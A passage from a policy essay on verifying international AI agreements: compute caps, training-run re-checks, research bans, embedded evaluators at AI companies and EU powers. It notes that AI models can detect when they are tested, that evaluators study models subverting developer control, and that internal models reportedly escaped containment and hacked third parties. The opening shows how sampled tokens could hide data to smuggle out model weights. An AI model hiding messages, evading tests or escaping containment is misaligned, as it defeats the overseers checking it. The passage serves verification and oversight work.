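The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, and an operator could steer those choices to spell out a hidden message. Re-running the answers exposes most of this. But computers can round numbers slightly differently on each run, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits of information per token. With a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would leak 40 megabits per second,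 enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about three weeks. Several groups have made models give exactly the same output when re-run under fixed conditions, which could prevent most of this leakage.

The archive is itself a burden, because the operator has to keep everything its customers sent and received for as long as the agreement requires, in order to answer any later challenge. The draft favors rechecking old records with better software, so that a cheater has to fool future tools as well as present ones. Inspectors would lose that chance if operators kept only the sampled records to protect customers' privacy. For a compute cap, that loss seems acceptable, because the rule doesn't depend on what customers asked.

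### Re-running part of a training run

Training is harder to record than chatbot use. A group of a few hundred chips can produce a chatbot's answer, and inspectors can tap the cables around that group. A large training run connects the whole cluster, and its chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside, so inspectors would have to treat the cluster as one unit or sample its internal traffic.

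Inspectors could also re-run parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*, and give inspectors a hash of each one as it was saved. Inspectors would later pick some stretches between checkpoints at random. For each stretch, computers in the sealed room would load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint. If it did, inspectors could trust the declared number of operations for that stretch.

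Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 100 days and the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, dividing the run into 2,400 one-hour stretches. As with missing chips, a random sample of 60 would probably expose a developer who had lied about one stretch in 20. But repeating those 60 hours of training would take 500 trusted chips 50 days. With a checkpoint every minute, the same test would take 20 hours, but the developer would have to store 144 petabytes of checkpoints for a one-terabyte model and interrupt training to write them. The test also wouldn't reveal other runs on the same chips, so inspectors would still need the compute accounts.

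Mathematical proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Lawfare explains the principle: one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. The draft treats this as a backup plan because producing the proofs is still slow. Researchers using one graphics chip needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation the chip can do in about a second. That may be fast enough to check a few hundred samples of a modest model, but not whole training runs.

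### Testing the finished model

Inspectors could also test the trained model. If a company said it had stayed under a cap but its new model was far more capable than the last, the company would have to explain the jump. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes this test among its methods but warns that it isn't conclusive. Researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from the resources used to build it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

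The same lack of understanding explains why so many proposals measure computation. Scher and Thiergart think states might ideally approve a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, before a developer builds the system. They used compute thresholds instead because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for anyone to know what a good safety case would contain.

Testing a model only once it is finished can also be too late. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, which no test of the model can reveal, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model.

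### When limits reach research

Better AI methods would weaken a compute cap over time, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on some AI research as well. It leaves open which research they should ban.

Much of that research uses too little computing power to find. Scher cites a study of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop roughly half of them. Eight H100s fit in one server, which could perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

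Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret team would eventually need a large cluster. Large clusters would be monitored, and inspectors could examine each training run there for unfamiliar methods. Expertise is also scarce. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people are likely to matter for frontier research. But AI systems may soon do most of that research, and they are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. Scher notes, however, that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

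Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | AI review of all code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication |
| Work on declared chips | 5 | Checking training code and data, screening what people ask AI models |
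| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research from being built or leaked |

Five of these, including all three in the last row, aren't verification in the usual sense, but they would still give other states more confidence. Several of the others have precedents in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

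Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against secret projects, and automated review to work best in declared companies. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations to a person. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had tricked the reviewer and that it had seen all the code.

The risks Scher names include political repression, the suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of secrets. Whistleblower channels pose little of this risk, but a government with the power to interview AI researchers, search their computers and control what they publish could use it against researchers who criticized the government. Screening AI conversations would affect the most people, because it would cover everyone who uses a chatbot on a monitored chip. A treaty on research could therefore reduce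 citizens' privacy much more than a compute cap would, even if the state itself had few secrets to protect.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have already let outsiders see some of what treaty inspectors would want. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access like that of Anthropic's employees. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as information about its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions.

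Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. The categories include customers' data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in the largest banks.

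The comparison overstates METR's powers, because a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the terms came out, arguing that METR had too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The freedom to publish answers part of the objection, since a company that threw out its evaluators would have to explain why, but Anthropic could still revoke METR's access.

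OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can sample checkpoints and look through records of the model's behavior during the run. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to an outside check on a training run.

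Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the conditions for one of the four. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, and OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says this isn't comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and an OpenAI oversight committee will get the unredacted findings.

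The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in interviews unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

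### The EU's powers

The European Union can require developers to give it access. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Unless the developer can show that the model poses no systemic risk, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

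The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It can ask for documents, including a record of the computing used in training. If the documents leave doubts, or its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or have independent experts do it. The developer may have to give them access to the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

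These powers come from the EU's control of a large market, much as FATF's influence comes from banks. An American developer that wants European customers has to accept them whether or not Washington approves, so the EU can already examine other countries' frontier models. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and a model that a company builds only for its own research may never be covered. The rules for general-purpose models also don't provide for data center visits, so the Commission starts from the developer's own count of its computing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting can't replace outside checks.

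### A company's guest and a rival's inspector

Evaluators inside a company and inspectors from a rival state might read the same files, but for different reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators and have their own reasons to learn whether a model deceives its users. A treaty inspector would be looking for a violation that the company, and perhaps its government, wanted to hide.

The conditions that make the present arrangements acceptable would therefore make an inspection ineffective. A state hiding a forbidden model could put it in the internal-only category that Transluce can't write about, and an employee's tip about a secret run would be little use if the company had to confirm it first. The model design details that METR may have to leave out could be what an inspector needed to explain how a run was so efficient. Beijing would also have little reason to rely on an American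 nonprofit that sees Anthropic's work through Anthropic's own computers.

A company can also sue an evaluator who leaks its secrets, whereas a rival government may reward its inspector for stealing them. Treaty negotiators could still borrow from these pilots. For instance, a neutral agency could adopt the rule that evaluators may report every refused request, and a state would find it hard to object to a public list of what it had declined to show.

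### The six questions answered

| Question | Sealed records and re-runs | Monitoring of research | Evaluators inside companies | EU powers over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | Computers trusted by each side and by a third party; inspectors choose the samples | Auditors, software and intelligence agencies | Private organizations that the company accepts | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
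| What do they see? | Hashes and short verdicts | Code, research plans, researchers' devices and perhaps users' conversations | Unreleased models, training records and staff, within agreed limits | Documents, the model and possibly its source code |
| Where? | In a sealed room at the data center | In laboratories, on work devices and wherever a secret project might be | In the company's offices, on its equipment | Mostly from a distance |
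| With whose consent? | The state agrees in advance; the operator must store its records | The state agrees; researchers may have little choice | The company's, which it can withdraw | The developer must comply to sell in the EU; its home government has no veto |
| How often? | Taps run all the time; inspectors sample at random | Continuously | For six weeks or several months at OpenAI; ongoing at Anthropic | When documents leave doubts or scientists raise an alert |
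| What follows a bad finding? | An investigation under agreed rules, to separate faults from cheating | Closer inspection, possibly prosecution | A public report, with redactions | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |

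## How sovereignty costs grow under each kind of rule

Reading a state's own report is the least intrusive way for outsiders to check its compliance, and searching its researchers' computers is among the most intrusive. The table compares the main cases. States already use the checks in the first four rows, except the product tests, which any skilled person can run. The last two rows are proposals.

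| Check | Who looks? | What do they see? | Where? | With whose consent? | How often? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1540 matrix | UN experts and diplomats | Reports and laws | New York | The state's, at each step | Every few years | A blank field |
| Tests of AI products on sale | Any skilled tester | Answers that customers get | Anywhere | Nobody's, though a company can close an account | As often as testers like | Bad publicity |
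| FATF evaluation | Officials of other governments | Cases, statistics, interviews | Meeting rooms in the country | The state's, under pressure from banks | About every six years | A roadmap, at worst a public listing |
| IAEA safeguards | An agency's staff | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Inside the plants | Given in advance for whole classes of visit | From constant cameras to almost never | A report to the Board, perhaps to the Security Council |
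| Accounts and visits for a compute cap | An agency's staff or a rival's officials | Chips, meters and job logs, perhaps code | Inside data centers | Given in advance | Constant meters and random visits | Questions, closer inspection, perhaps a pause |
| Checks on AI research | Auditors, software, intelligence agencies | Code, plans, researchers' devices | Laboratories and work computers | The state's; researchers have little choice | Constantly | Closer inspection, perhaps prosecution |

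The kind of rule affects what outsiders see, but not the consequences of a bad finding. Outsiders checking misuse rules look at how a government deals with criminals, while those checking a limit on a state's own technology have to look at the technology. Those consequences vary under both kinds of rule: a FATF listing can reduce foreign investment in a country, while North Korea's refusal of a special inspection brought no UN sanctions at the time.

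### Reporting costs officials' time

A government that reports on a misuse rule has to find the relevant laws, draft the missing ones and get several ministries to agree on the answers. The work grows with the number of duties in the rule, and the burden is heavier for states with fewer capable officials. If a new rule on AI misuse takes two experienced lawyers a full year, a government with 200 such lawyers gives up 1 percent of their time, while one with eight gives up a quarter. Neither government has to show outsiders anything it wouldn't publish anyway.

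A government short of lawyers may copy a model law written abroad, or let a donor pay consultants to draft one. It then loses some control over its own statutes, though it can amend them later. Other governments can reduce the burden by paying for help, but they can't do this for a state worried about its secrets.

The work also decreases over time, because a country needs to pass its main law on AI misuse only once, and later reports mostly update the first. The burden does not grow with technical strength, since a state with a leading AI company files much the same report as a state with none. It does grow if other governments want proof of enforcement, because officials then have to collect cases and statistics and prepare for assessors. Even then, the burden is mainly lost time and embarrassment.

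### How many chips a cap reaches

Under a frontier limit, a state's sovereignty cost depends on how many of its sites the rule covers, what secrets those sites hold, and how freely outsiders may search for undeclared sites. The level of the compute threshold affects all three.

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the speed in the earlier examples, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run is the size of the run divided by that figure:

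- 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips
- 10^24 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 320 chips

A site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find, can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. In that time, a secret site would need about 30,000 chips to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 330 to break a cap of 10^24. Over a year, about 80 chips would be enough to break the lower cap.

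Published caps on training compute differ by a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a strict cap on total training compute. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27. A 90-day run at 10^27 FLOP would take 320,000 H100s, which would draw about 320 megawatts. Only a few companies and governments could afford such a site, let alone hide it.

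The number of places an inspector might have to consider grows quickly as the cap falls. A 2023 study estimated that at most 1,325 data centers are above 10 megawatts, but that 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these data centers have no AI chips, but an outsider needs some evidence to rule each one out. A 0.1-megawatt data center also looks much like any mid-size commercial electricity customer, and there are millions of those.

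Nobody seems to have a reliable count of AI sites in each country, and the best figures track who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. If 1 percent of those 3.36 million chips were in secret sites, they would be enough for one 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP or about 100 runs of 10^24. A low cap therefore gives inspectors reason to look in countries that have never trained a frontier model.

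### Better algorithms lower the cap

A cap that starts high enough to be easy to enforce must be lowered over time to stay effective, because better training methods keep weakening it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when a cap comes into force.

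| Years after the cap starts | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^23 | 130 |

Governments that wanted to keep this capability out of reach would have to lower the cap every year. Within about 13 months, a site able to reach the capability in 90 days would be too small for satellites to find reliably. After a little more than four years, the cap would fall to 10^24. Each reduction brings more sites under the rule, so every state gives up more sovereignty without making a new commitment.

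The rate is uncertain because it is an average over past years, and progress also comes in jumps. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone brought a sevenfold saving, almost two years of average progress, according to the same study. A ban on some research could slow the trend, though checking such a ban is even more intrusive. AI systems that do research could speed it up, and an estimate from 2024 takes little account of them. Better chips have a similar effect, because they fit more computation into a smaller building.

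Finke's example agreement moves the other way and raises its cap in steps. The two movements can coexist if safety research advances fast enough.

### What a low cap would ask of states

The MIRI draft sets a low cap. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further, since their weights are already public and nobody can recall them. Aaron Scher and his three coauthors chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve.

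The draft treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have to find all such groups on its territory and place them in declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Each state would also give a new international body a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but anyone moving them would need the body's approval and have to give 14 days' notice.

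A university in a country with no AI industry might have 24 H100s in three servers, which would count as a covered group. At the speed used above, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after 12 days of training. To train for longer, it would first have to show the body all its code and training data and get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility. Either inspector could refuse. The body could exempt activities such as medical research, but the country would depend on the body's decision.

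Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP at this speed and about five years to reach 10^24. The draft gives 7.3 days and two years because it assumes that the chips use less precise arithmetic and do useful work half the time. Either way, a group of chips just under the limit is a poor way to break the ban, so the ban's supporters would tolerate unmonitored groups of that size.

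Nuclear safeguards suspend most checks on the 99 states with very little to inspect. The MIRI draft gives no similar relief to a small state whose university or bank owns 17 H100s. Even a state with no H100s could be searched, since its territory would be a good place to hide chips.

Under the draft's rules for searches, the host must grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand. Until inspectors arrive, officials from another state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state can face up to 20 inspections a year. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, decides by consensus whether to demand an inspection. Read literally, this lets each of the two block inspections of its own territory, while every other state has to accept what they agree on. The search right is therefore weakest where frontier AI is most advanced, although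 the two countries would still run their own intelligence operations against each other.

The draft treaty would also affect states that don't join. Members would generally refuse to sell them AI chips. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers, whether or not it had signed. A treaty normally can't impose duties on a state that hasn't consented to it, and the draft's appeal to self-defense is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

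The draft defends this as something states already do, citing examples such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the strikes on Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025. Writing the practice down would let the parties add limits, such as a public statement of aims and a ban on annexing territory. This is reasonable, but a rule authorizing attacks on outsiders could also make such attacks more common. The draft concedes that political will for the whole agreement doesn't exist, and suggests that governments start with information exchanges and build up to the rest.

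### Revealing enough, but not too much

Whether states accept a sovereignty cost depends on more than its size. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) models when they will. In the model, monitoring has to reveal enough to convince the other side that a state is complying, without revealing so much that it endangers that state. If no level of monitoring does both, the states arm, even though both would be better off with a deal.

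In simplified form, let *t* be how much a check reveals. Two conditions have to hold:

- *p*(*t*) × *L* > *G*, the same deterrence condition as for the sealed-room system: the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating
- *H*(*t*) < *B*, where *H*(*t*) is the harm a rival could do with what it learns, and *B* is what the inspected state gains from the agreement

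Both *p* and *H* rise as *t* rises. If a state would lose 100 units by getting caught and gain 20 by cheating, inspectors need at least a one-in-five chance of catching it. If the forbidden technology would bring a gain of 80, they need at least a four-in-five chance. The check must then reveal more, and the harm may exceed the agreement's value.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors would expose its leaders and defenses to attack, so it obstructed them even after giving up most of what they were looking for. In the model, inspections harm states that comply as well as those that cheat, which explains why an honest government may refuse them.

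A misuse rule easily meets both conditions. Most governments gain nothing when terrorists misuse AI, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to deter them from cheating. Checking their laws reveals little that a rival could use. Inspecting security on site is riskier because a list of poorly guarded biological laboratories would help terrorists, so the inspectors would have to keep their findings secret.

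Limits on frontier development vary more in how intrusive they are to check. Counting chips exposes little that would help a competitor, but confirming what the chips computed can expose code, data and the model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, with the right to question them about their work. These inspectors would catch a lot, but they would also learn how a company's best engineers solve problems.

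A falling cap makes both conditions harder to meet. Violations become smaller, so a check that used to catch most of them now misses many, and inspectors have to look more closely to catch as many as before. They also have to look in more places, including military sites that have nothing to do with AI. There may be a level of monitoring that the United States and China could both accept for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it is hard to see one for 10^24 without much better technology.

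The harm also falls unevenly. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies would have more to lose from opening their laboratories. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that it is hard to compensate a leading state for giving up its lead. They think verified limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead, while each is still unsure whether it would win.

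### Does the subject of a rule decide how intrusive it is?

FATF assessors question a country's police about private crime, which is the best evidence against a simple contrast between AI misuse rules and limits on frontier development. A determined group of states could have assessors question police about AI misuse in the same way.

Governments could also check a frontier limit lightly, by accepting each other's reports on training runs and relying on satellites for the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention, which limits states' own weapons, has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union signed it and flagrantly violated it. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted the convention anyway because they thought biological weapons added little to nuclear ones, so a rival's violation wouldn't be a critical threat. Few governments would worry so little about a rival's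 secret AI project.

Whether a rule covers misuse or development affects how much damage outsiders can do by inspecting closely, but it doesn't determine how closely they inspect. An inspector who learned everything about a frontier laboratory could give away its main advantage, which no FATF assessor can do. States can get strong assurance that a misuse rule is being followed while giving up fairly little sovereignty, until they start to ask what unreleased models can do.

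### Fewer inspectors, more power in one place

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a different difficulty, that close monitoring may be the wrong thing to measure. They describe an *international monopoly*, in which one international body controls the most advanced AI or the chips needed to build it, and all nations share the benefits under agreed rules. Any large training run outside the body would break the rules, so inspectors would no longer have to work out whether a state's run was permitted. Violations would be easier to spot, so states would have to reveal less.

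The idea goes back to 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, concluded that a system relying on inspection offered no prospect of security while nations raced to build nuclear weapons. It proposed that an international authority control all uranium and thorium, including the mines, but the plan failed.

Under a monopoly, outsiders watch a state less but restrict it more. A state under a compute cap can still build its own AI up to the limit, but under a monopoly it would depend on a body that other states might capture. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that this could erode sovereignty.

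A monopoly may also reduce monitoring less than it first appears. It removes the need to look inside training runs but does little to reduce the search for hidden chips, because the body would still need to track chips to stop anyone from building a rival system. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that some form of worldwide checking would still be necessary if models of modest size could help someone make biological weapons. They also hope that a large enough lead would discourage competitors from trying, but that depends on larger scale continuing to produce better AI, and the falling cost of a given capability weakens that hope.

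In their survey of arms control treaties, they find no clear case since the mid-19th century of a great power accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which it had no substitute. The MIRI draft cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty is a good precedent for states agreeing to be bound, but it had no inspectors and hardly needed them, since battleships are hard to hide.

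### What states could lose without a limit

These costs include only what states give up by accepting a rule, but states may also lose control of their affairs without one. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed to recent cases in which AI models that companies were using internally escaped containment and hacked third parties. If a foreign company's model breaks into a government's networks, that government loses some control over its territory without getting anything in return through an agreement.

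The MIRI draft, which supports strict limits, argues that superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify extreme measures. Anyone who accepts that figure would consider 20 inspections a year a trivial burden. Others think the danger is much smaller, or expect to manage it with better security and safety research, and they would consider the same inspections an enormous burden for a speculative gain.

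The argument is a good reason to accept a high cost, but it doesn't make the cost low. It is also stronger for some states than for others. A country with no AI industry can't slow the race by itself and would suffer from an accident as much as anyone. It has more to gain from a limit than the United States or China, and it gives up less by accepting one. But the MIRI draft would open its universities to foreign inspectors without giving it a vote on the Council. Such countries would have more reason to grant access if the treaty also gave them a say.

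### Inspecting the regulator

One way to lower the sovereignty cost is to have outsiders inspect a government's regulator while the regulator oversees the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would harmonize and certify national AI rules. Each regulator would require its own companies to give notice of very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report how they used their data centers and submit models for testing. States without a certified system would not be allowed to import advanced AI chips.

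This resembles FATF, except that the pressure comes from chips rather than bank transfers. Belfield thinks the pressure could be strong because so few companies make the parts. The goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government could also adapt rules it already has. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China has built a system of mandatory model registration and testing over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The United States might find certification harder, since its planned federal testing is voluntary.

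Certification works best where the government is honest but might be careless, which is the usual case for a misuse rule. It shows that a regulator has enough staff and the right powers, but not that it would report its own army for breaking a compute cap. The pressure to get certified is also weakest on the two leading powers, because China makes some of its own chips and the United States controls much of the technology behind everyone else's. Belfield's plan reflects this problem, since its later stages include trial inspections of data centers by the agency.

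A treaty could still use certification for most of its members and send inspectors to the few with large clusters. The university with 24 chips would then avoid foreign inspections, as long as the other parties trusted its government to report honestly.

### Covering secrets

Sealed rooms, hashes that reveal tampering, and random sampling would let inspectors confirm facts about a training run without seeing the model or its code. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these methods would raise the chance of catching a violation without raising the harm to the inspected state. If engineers can make them work, they are the most promising way to lower the sovereignty cost of inspecting declared sites.

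Emery-Xu and colleagues identify a problem that better engineering may not remove. Each side has to understand a device thoroughly to trust it, but the better a rival understands the device, the more easily it can interfere with it. They leave open whether anyone can resolve this conflict.

Some devices also replace one sovereignty cost with another. If large training runs needed a digital key from each major power, nobody would have to read the code to rule out unapproved runs, but any key holder could stop a run. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's network than a key to their own. The MIRI draft mentions similar switches as an option but does not include them.

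The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. That could make the treaty acceptable to armies, but it could also seem unfair to states whose sites get full inspections. Devices that protect secrets don't help much in the search for undeclared sites, because inspectors can install equipment only in buildings they already know about. As the cap falls and the search makes up more of the inspectors' work, these devices reduce a smaller share of the total intrusion on sovereignty.

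### The right to leave

States can also limit what they give up by keeping the right to withdraw. Finke reviewed eight treaties and agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A withdrawal can remain in dispute long afterward, and the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

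A treaty that says nothing about withdrawal can be harder to leave than one with a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke therefore ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification when choosing how an AI agreement should end, but below making sure that the dangers have passed. A council of experts that decided when to lift the cap might judge the dangers well, but governments could see it as a further loss of control.

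Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would let a state react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year, so both proposals have precedents.

The length of the notice period matters because AI chips stay useful after a state leaves. A country with a declared cluster of 50,000 H100s could begin a forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP on the day its notice expired and finish in about 58 days. Four months' notice would give other states roughly six months between the first warning and the finished model. Twelve months' notice would give them about fourteen, enough to negotiate, prepare defenses or start a run of their own.

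The MIRI draft closes this gap by requiring a departing state to hand over or disable all its covered chips and chip-making equipment during the notice period. Even after leaving, the state could be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms might be tolerable for a state with a few university clusters. The United States or China would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave, so the right to leave would be worth very little to either.

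If states could keep their chips when they left the agreement, the other parties would have a reason to watch each member more closely. They would have to know at all times how fast it could train a forbidden model after leaving, so they would want precise information about how many chips it had, how those chips were connected and what spare parts it held.
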